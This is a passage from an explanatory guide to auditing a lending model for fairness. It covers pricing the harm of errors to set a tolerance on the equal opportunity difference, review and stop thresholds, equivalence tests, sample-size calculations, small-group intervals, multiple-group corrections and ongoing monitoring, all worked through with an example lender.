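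Next, the lender should **put a price on the harm**. Its cutoff already puts a price on mistakes, as Weerts and colleagues point out. Since the lender loses $1,500 on a default and earns $1,000 on a repaid loan, it makes the most money by approving everyone whose chance of repaying is at least

1,500 / (1,500 + 1,000) = 60%

This calculation leaves out the costs to applicants. Suppose a wrongful refusal also costs the applicant $3,000, as above, and a default costs the borrower $1,000 in fees and more expensive credit. The total costs are then $2,500 for a default and $4,000 for a wrongful refusal, and the break-even chance of repayment falls to 2,500/6,500, or 38%.

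The lender can compare this with the separate cutoffs it considered earlier. Moving the EOD from −0.08 to −0.04 meant approving 45 more protected applicants, of whom 20 (44%) would repay, so those loans are worth making at these prices. Moving it from −0.04 to zero meant approving another 55, of whom 20 (36%) would repay, which is slightly too few. These prices therefore support a limit of about 0.04.

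This result depends heavily on the cost of a default. If a default costs the borrower $3,000, as much as a wrongful refusal costs a qualified applicant, the break-even chance is 53% and neither step is worthwhile. The calculation also includes no value for equality itself, so it would equally support extra loans to unprotected applicants with the same chance of repaying. Someone who thinks an unequal chance is wrong in itself would want a tighter limit than this calculation gives.

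The third step is to check the ratio of FNRs, which is now 1.4. If the lender's managers decide they couldn't defend a ratio above 1.25, the EOD can be no lower than −0.05. The choice of 1.25 is still a judgment, but a ratio is easier to discuss with applicants than a difference between two TPRs. A lender with an unprotected TPR of 0.95 would need an EOD no lower than −0.0125 to stay within the same limit.

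The lender should also find out what gap it could achieve with another model. It searched for alternatives and found a model with an EOD of −0.04 that earned $10,000 less. Suppose that model differs only in approving 40 more protected applicants, half of whom repay. That 50% repayment rate is above the 38% break-even point, and with this model the lender doesn't need separate cutoffs by race. A limit of 0.10 would allow the lender to keep refusing qualified people whom it could approve at a modest cost.

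How much closer to zero it should go depends on what the lender would have to give up to remove the remaining gap. In a simulation, *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) removed almost half of a gap with about a quarter of the accuracy loss that came from trying to remove all of it. The paper studied numerical predictions and demographic parity, so the proportions may differ for loan approvals and the EOD. But with separate cutoffs, the example lender also gives up more to close the second half of the gap than the first.

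Before it searches for alternative models, the lender should decide how much accuracy or profit it would give up. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) examines how gaps in TPRs vary across models with nearly the same error rate, using German credit records and two other datasets. In one case it describes, when the allowed loss of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points, one group's predictions were 32% more likely than the other group's to change between models. When the allowed loss was two points, they were 14% less likely to change. A lender that sets the allowance after seeing such results can choose the allowance that makes its preferred model look best.

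For the same reason, the lender should **fix the limit before seeing the result it will judge**. For example, Tang and colleagues analysed COMPAS data on 2,174 people rated as medium or high risk and found, with 90% confidence, that the share who reoffended was at least 2.5 percentage points higher among Black defendants than among White defendants. This is a violation if the tolerance is one point but not if it is three, so someone who already knew the figure could have chosen a tolerance to reach either verdict.

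The example lender already knows that its EOD is −0.08, and it needs past data to learn what other models can achieve, so it can use last year's applicants to set the limit and next year's to test it. It should record the limit, the prices and the definition of default with a date, and have someone other than the model's developers approve them.

Finally, the lender should **separate the level that triggers a review from the level that stops use**. It can tolerate more false alarms when starting a review, because an unnecessary review takes only some staff time, while withdrawing a sound model disrupts the business and may harm applicants. Tang and colleagues therefore propose a strict test for declaring a violation and more sensitive ones for early warnings. They simulated audits of 26 groups at once. When every group was exactly at the limit, the strict test wrongly flagged at least one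 group in 5% of audits, and the most sensitive test did so in 90%. When every group was well over the limit, the strict test caught 12% of the violations and the most sensitive caught 46%.

The example lender could adopt these levels:

| Level | EOD | Reason | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Below −0.05 or above +0.05 | The ratio of FNRs exceeds 1.25 when the protected group is behind, and a known model can reach −0.04 | Staff check the data, look for the cause and compare other models |
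| Stop | −0.08 or below, or +0.08 or above | The gap is at least twice what a known and affordable model can achieve | The lender replaces the model |

The limits are the same in both directions because this lender has no evidence that a refusal does more harm in one group. Its current model would pass with the common band of ±0.1 but reaches the stop level set here. If data on next year's applicants confirm the gap, the lender should switch to the alternative model.

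A stop level only makes sense if there is something better to switch to. Bambauer and Zarsky recommend asking whether decisions would be fairer without the system, since people make biased errors too. If the lender's only fallback was a team of loan officers with an EOD of −0.12, stopping the model at −0.08 would leave more of the protected group's qualified applicants without loans. The lender should then keep the model running while it develops a replacement, and set a deadline for the replacement.

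## Testing whether a measured difference lies inside the band

After choosing a limit, a lender has to decide whether its measured EOD meets it. The example lender's −0.08 comes from one year's applicants. If different people had applied, the same model and cutoff would have given a somewhat different figure, perhaps −0.06 or −0.11, so chance alone could put the lender outside a limit of 0.1.

Hardt and colleagues chose to "ignore the effect of finite sample perturbations" because they expected samples to give very accurate estimates when groups and outcomes are reasonably well balanced. That was sensible with about 300,000 credit scores. It is less safe for the example lender, which has 5,000 applicants, only a tenth of whom are qualified members of the protected group.

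### How precise the estimate is

The standard error measures the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For the EOD, it is

standard error = √[ TPR₁ × (1 − TPR₁) / n₁ + TPR₂ × (1 − TPR₂) / n₂ ]

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of qualified applicants in the two groups. For the example lender, this gives

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 500 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 3,000) = 0.021

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so here it runs from about −0.12 to −0.04. If the lender repeated the measurement on many new samples of applicants, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true EOD.

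The smaller group causes most of the uncertainty. Doubling the number of qualified unprotected applicants would barely change the standard error, but doubling the number of qualified protected applicants would cut it to 0.016.

An EOD usually needs more data than a comparison of approval rates because it uses only the actual positives in each group. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives sample sizes for a model that predicts which Americans have high incomes. An auditor would need 1,379 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the model's 11-point TPR gap between White and Black people. Detecting the smaller, nine-point gap in positive predictions would take only 855.

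Those figures assume that the auditor samples the groups in the best proportions, which rarely match the population's. By the same method, an auditor of the example lender should draw 58% of the sample from protected applicants. About 2,640 applicants would then give the same precision as the lender's 5,000, of whom only 20% are protected. The lender doesn't have that many protected applicants in one year, but an auditor who pays for each record and can draw on several years could save a lot of money.

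The standard error matters only if the lender wants to know how its policy treats applicants in general. If it wants to know only how the policy treated last year's applicants, and it knows who would have repaid, the EOD is exactly −0.08. An auditor judging whether to keep a model usually cares about future applicants too, and so needs the interval. The interval accounts only for random variation in who applied. If the lender has misjudged which refused applicants would have repaid, a larger sample will narrow the interval without correcting that error.

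### Inside the band, or shown to be inside?

The example lender's estimate of −0.08 is inside the band of ±0.1. The whole 95% interval is below zero, so the gap is clearly not zero. But the interval also extends past −0.1, so the data don't show that the true gap is smaller than the limit. If the true EOD were −0.10, the lender would still measure an EOD at or above −0.08 about 18% of the time.

The most common mistake is to test whether the gap is zero, find no significant difference and conclude that a lender treats the groups alike. Suppose a small lender approves 33 of 50 qualified protected applicants and 40 of 50 qualified unprotected ones. Its EOD is −0.14, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to +0.03. The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't significant, but the data are also compatible with a gap of 30 percentage points.

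Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, point out that a test against zero fails with large samples too, because it will detect a gap too small to matter. They recommend an equivalence test, a method from drug regulation for showing that two medicines have nearly the same effect. The test starts from the assumption that the gap is at or beyond the limit, rather than from equality, and finds the gap to be within the limit only if the data rule that assumption out.

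With a band of ±0.1, the lender runs two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate:

1. Do the data rule out an EOD of −0.1 or lower?
2. Do the data rule out an EOD of +0.1 or higher?

It passes only if both answers are yes. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies wholly inside the band gives the same result more quickly. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because it leaves out 5% at each end, matching the two tests. The example lender's 90% interval runs from −0.115 to −0.045, so the lender fails to show that its difference is inside the band.

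The table applies the three checks to this lender and to some invented ones. "Zero ruled out" uses the 95% interval.

| Lender | Qualified applicants (protected / unprotected) | EOD | 90% interval | Estimate inside ±0.1? | Zero ruled out? | Shown to be inside ±0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example lender | 500 / 3,000 | −0.08 | −0.115 to −0.045 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Small lender | 50 / 50 | −0.14 | −0.284 to +0.004 | No | No | No |
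| Lender with TPRs of 0.79 and 0.80 | 500 / 3,000 | −0.01 | −0.042 to +0.022 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Large bank with TPRs of 0.79 and 0.80 | 50,000 / 300,000 | −0.01 | −0.013 to −0.007 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The large bank has a statistically significant gap and still passes easily. The small lender has no significant gap and comes nowhere near passing.

*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes an audit of software that helps decide whether a health insurer will cover a treatment. The audit compares error rates between groups and finds no meaningful disparity only if the 95% interval for the difference lies within five percentage points of zero. Anterior chose five points because it was the smallest difference the company considered material in that work. The 95% interval makes this check slightly stricter than the usual equivalence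 test.

### Who has to prove what

An equivalence test assumes that the gap is outside the band, so the lender must show that it is inside. Other tests assume that the gap is inside the band and require the accuser to show that it isn't. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) takes this second approach, as does the strict test of Tang and colleagues. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, call the first assumption the pessimist's and the second the optimist's, and compare the optimist's to "innocent until proven guilty".

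Singh and colleagues suggest that the choice should depend on who is testing the model. An outside auditor who wants to declare a model unfair should have to prove it, while a company that wants to declare its model fair may prefer to reverse the test. This seems right, since whoever makes the claim has to support it.

The choice of test matters most when there is little data. Consider a lender with 50 qualified protected applicants, 300 qualified unprotected applicants, and a TPR of 0.80 for the unprotected group. Because the sample is so small, the optimist's test would detect a true EOD of −0.20, twice the limit, only about 39% of the time, and the lender would have practically no chance of passing the pessimist's test even if its true EOD were zero.

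Huang and Hooker avoid this by allowing three verdicts. A system passes if the whole interval is inside the band and fails if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which doesn't count as a pass and should lead to more data collection or another step agreed in advance. With a year of data, the example lender gets this verdict for a band of ±0.1. It also gets it for ±0.05, because its 90% interval includes values on both sides of −0.05.

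### How many qualified applicants it takes

The power of an equivalence test is the chance that a lender whose true gap is inside the band will pass. Suppose both groups have a true TPR of 0.80 and the same number of qualified applicants, n. For 80% power,

n = 2 × 0.80 × 0.20 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / limit²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate of each test. The 1.282 allows a 10% chance of failing on each side, or 20% in total. With these values, halving the limit quadruples the required sample, from about 275 qualified applicants per group for a limit of 0.1 to about 1,100 for a limit of 0.05.

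Huang and Hooker's general formula accounts only for the risk of failing at one limit, which is a good approximation when the true gap is well to one side of zero. If the true gap is zero, the formula would give 198 applicants per group, and the lender would pass only 60% of the time with samples of that size.

Showing that the difference lies inside the band is harder when the true gap is inside the band but not zero, because the estimate tends to be closer to the limit. The next table keeps the unprotected group's TPR at 0.80 and lowers the protected group's.

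| True EOD | Qualified applicants needed per group, band of ±0.1 | Band of ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 | 1,100 |
| −0.02 | 335 | 2,280 |
| −0.04 | 590 | 21,200 |
| −0.08 | 5,590 | Outside the band |

The example lender has six times as many qualified applicants in its unprotected group, so it needs fewer in the protected group than it would if the groups were equal in size. With no true gap, 160 qualified protected applicants would be enough for ±0.1 and 640 for ±0.05. But if the lender's true EOD is −0.08, it needs about 3,500 to show that it is inside ±0.1. Collecting that many would take seven years at the present rate, so reducing the gap would be a quicker way to pass.

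Even the alternative model with an EOD of −0.04 would have only about a 12% chance of passing a ±0.05 test on one year's data. That is not in itself a reason to wait before switching, because comparing two models is much easier than proving that either is inside a band. The lender can test both on the same applicants, so chance variation in who applied affects both results almost equally. Suppose that on fresh data the alternative approves everyone the current model does and 20 more of the 500 qualified protected applicants. The EOD improves by 0.04, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.06. The lender can be confident that the alternative narrows the gap, but not that the remaining gap is below 0.05.

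The choice of statistical method also affects how much data an audit needs. *FairTree* (2026) simulated audits of 500 people in which the smaller group had between 50 and 250 members. One test for differences in model error had high power even when the smaller group was a fifth of the sample, while another had low power at every group size. Both tests detect differences, and showing that a difference is small generally takes more data than detecting a large one.

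### Figures that change with the sample

Researchers often divide a dataset at random, train a model on one part and test it on the rest. Bellamy and colleagues did this 25 times for each of three datasets when they introduced AIF360. On the census income data, the fairness metrics, including the EOD and the AOD, varied much more between splits than accuracy did. The uncertainty was substantially higher for German Credit, which has only 1,000 records.

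The formula explains most of this. Each test set from German Credit had 300 people. Even if all of them were good risks, split equally between two groups with TPRs of 0.80, the EOD would have a standard error of 0.046, and its 95% interval would be almost as wide as the whole ±0.1 band. Accuracy uses all 300 people, so at 75% its standard error would be 0.025. A report that a method brought the EOD on German Credit from −0.12 to −0.07 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many splits the figures came from.

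Random splits aren't a substitute for a confidence interval, though. They reuse the same people, so they can't show how much the results would change with new people. The model is also retrained for each split, which adds variation that is absent when a lender audits one finished model.

In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) used 20 random splits to examine the ±0.1 threshold. They looked mainly at gaps in the rate of favourable predictions between groups defined by race, age and sex. For one small group in the COMPAS data, the estimate was outside the band in about half of the splits and inside it in the rest. Their interval-based test found no significant gap for this group in any split.

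Ferrara and colleagues test whether the gap is zero. In one group from the census data, the estimated gap was within ±0.1, but their method still reported a violation because the group was large enough for the test to rule out zero. They count this as a success. For someone who tolerates small gaps, it is a false alarm, and an equivalence test would have passed the group if the confidence interval was narrow enough to fit within the tolerance.

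Computer arithmetic is a smaller source of variation. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, ran the same models on the same records, including California mortgage applications, while changing the hardware and numerical precision. Small changes in arithmetic altered some individual decisions but almost no audit results. More drastic shortcuts, like those companies use to run large models cheaply, had larger effects. One language model that predicted whether people had jobs had an equalized odds gap of 0.0515, which failed a 0.05 limit. When the model ran with less precise numbers, the gap was 0.0394, which passed.

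The verdict changed only when the confidence interval had already included the limit. Among one set of models, calculations that took less compute changed 6 of the 17 verdicts whose intervals included the limit and none of the other 43. A lender that reported "insufficient information" in such cases would have avoided most of the embarrassment of a changed verdict, but it should still audit the version of the model that it runs.

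### Intervals for small groups

The standard error formula is unreliable when a group has very few qualified applicants. Suppose a group has ten and the lender approves them all. The estimated TPR is 1, so the group's part of the formula is 1 × 0 / 10, or zero, which treats an estimate from ten people as exact. The EOD relative to the example lender's unprotected group would be +0.20, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.21.

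Bootstrapping doesn't help here. It redraws applicants from the data at random thousands of times, allowing repeats, and recalculates the EOD each time to see how much it varies. If all ten people were approved, every redrawn group will also have a TPR of 1. Ferrara and colleagues show the same failure in the census data, where both the formula and the bootstrap gave a group of two people an interval barely one percentage point wide.

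They recommend a Bayesian estimate for such groups. It starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible rate is before we see the data, and updates it with the counts. If the prior treats every TPR from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, then after ten approvals out of ten there is a 95% chance that the group's TPR is between about 0.72 and 1. The EOD is then between −0.09 and +0.20, a much more believable range for a sample of ten people.

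The prior affects the result when there is little data, so the analyst should state it. With larger groups, the Bayesian method, the bootstrap and the formula give almost the same interval. Ferrara and colleagues switch to the formula when each group has at least 30 people with each decision. For an EOD, this means at least 30 qualified applicants approved and 30 refused in each group. They also found wider intervals for equal opportunity than for approval rates in the same groups, as expected from the smaller counts.

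### Testing many groups

An auditor who tests enough groups will probably find a violation by chance. If 58 groups were all exactly at the limit and each test had a 5% error rate, independent tests would wrongly flag about three groups on average, and 95% of audits would wrongly flag at least one.

One of two approaches in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) deals with this by controlling the expected share of false flags when an auditor flags groups for investigation. Cherian and Candès applied it to 58 combinations of race, sex and age in the COMPAS data to flag groups whose false-positive rate was more than five percentage points above average, keeping the expected share of false flags to at most 10%.

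The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a standard way to control that share. With ten groups and a 10% target, the auditor lists the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. Each p-value is the chance of evidence at least this strong if the group were exactly at the limit. The auditor finds the last p-value that is no larger than its comparison figure and flags that group and all those before it. If the smallest p-values were 0.004, 0.018, 0.027 and 0.06, and the rest were larger than 0.1, the procedure would flag three groups. A cutoff of 0.01 for every group would flag only one.

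Tang and colleagues prove that their strict test works with this procedure if the groups don't overlap and the auditor already knows the rate each group is compared with. A lender that tests women and Black applicants separately breaks the first condition. It also has to estimate the unprotected group's TPR, though this matters less when that group is large.

Cherian and Candès are stricter when an auditor certifies that groups are treated acceptably, because they consider a false certificate worse than a false flag. They calculate bounds that are likely to hold for every group at once. Roughly, they resample the data many times, record the largest error across all the groups each time, and set the width of every group's interval from those errors. Small groups have larger errors, so the method adjusts for group size to keep them from making every interval too wide to be useful. A simple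 correction for 58 groups would instead widen each 95% interval from 1.96 standard errors to about 3.3.

A lender doesn't need this correction if it only wants to claim that all its groups are inside the band. The claim is false if even one group is outside, and that group has at most a 5% chance of passing its own equivalence test. But requiring every group to pass lowers the test's power. If ten groups each had an 80% chance of passing and the tests were independent, all ten would pass only 11% of the time.

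### Checking again every month

Monitoring a model over time creates the same problem. The example lender has about 42 qualified protected applicants a month, so the monthly EOD has a standard error of 0.074. If the true EOD stayed at −0.08 all year, the monthly figure would be outside ±0.1 about 40% of the time. Staff who investigated only in those months would be responding to sampling noise.

Repeating even a proper test makes a false alarm more likely. If the true gap is exactly at the limit, twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5% error rate, have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Repetition also makes it easier for a lender to get a pass it wants. A lender with a true EOD of −0.10 could run an equivalence test every quarter and publish the first success, which would have about an 18% chance of occurring within a year.

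The simplest remedy is to decide in advance how often to test and to divide the 5% error rate equally among the tests. With 12 tests a year, each would have an error rate of about 0.4%. Another option is to use confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them, but are wider at any given time than ordinary confidence intervals.

A rolling 12-month EOD is steadier than a monthly one but slower to show a change. If the lender's true EOD suddenly went from −0.08 to −0.16, the rolling figure would have reached only about −0.10 after three months. Because repayment records arrive late, the lender should also watch measures that are available immediately, such as each group's approval rate and scores. It should start a new series whenever it changes the model or the cutoff, because combining records from two models would not give a precise estimate for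 either one.

A year of data is enough for the review and stop levels in the previous section, but only by a small margin. A model with a true EOD of −0.05 would reach the stop level of −0.08 by chance in about 7% of years, and one with a true EOD of −0.08 would fail to trigger even a review in about 8%. The lender can accept those risks if it looks at the interval and the alternatives before it replaces the model.

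### When a group is too small to judge

Some groups will never have enough qualified applicants. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups from just six characteristics: three with two values each, one with three, ethnic background with nine, and nationality with 12. At the example lender, a group with fewer than about 44 qualified applicants couldn't pass a ±0.1 equivalence test even if its measured TPR exactly matched the unprotected group's 0.80.

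One response is to give small groups less weight, for example by multiplying each gap by the group's share of the population. Like a limit on shares of the whole applicant pool, this would barely protect small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues add that it discourages data collection, because a group with a larger share of the records would get more weight, and the same gap would be less likely to fall within the tolerance.

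It is better to keep the standard and admit that the data can't show whether the lender meets it. Suppose a group has 40 qualified applicants and the lender approves 30. The report should give those two counts, the EOD of −0.05, its 90% interval of −0.16 to +0.06, and the verdict "insufficient information". Readers can then see that a very large gap is unlikely but a 15-point gap is possible, which a green tick for being inside ±0.1 would hide.

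The lender can then look for more data. Three years of records would give it about 120 qualified applicants, if it used the same model throughout. It could also combine the group with a similar one, if there is reason to expect similar treatment, and say so.

Himmelreich and colleagues suggest asking whether the model performs well enough for a group, rather than equally well for everyone. If a lender approved 36 of a group's 40 qualified applicants, it could say with about 95% confidence that the group's TPR is at least 0.82. This test needs only that group's records, so it avoids the uncertainty of estimating a second rate. It limits how often qualified members of the group are refused, but it doesn't show that the EOD is small, since the other group's TPR might be 0.99.

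Finally, 40 applications are few enough to read. Staff could check the ten refusals for missing records, misread documents or rules that don't fit the applicants' circumstances. Any clear mistake would be worth correcting, even if the group never becomes large enough for a test.
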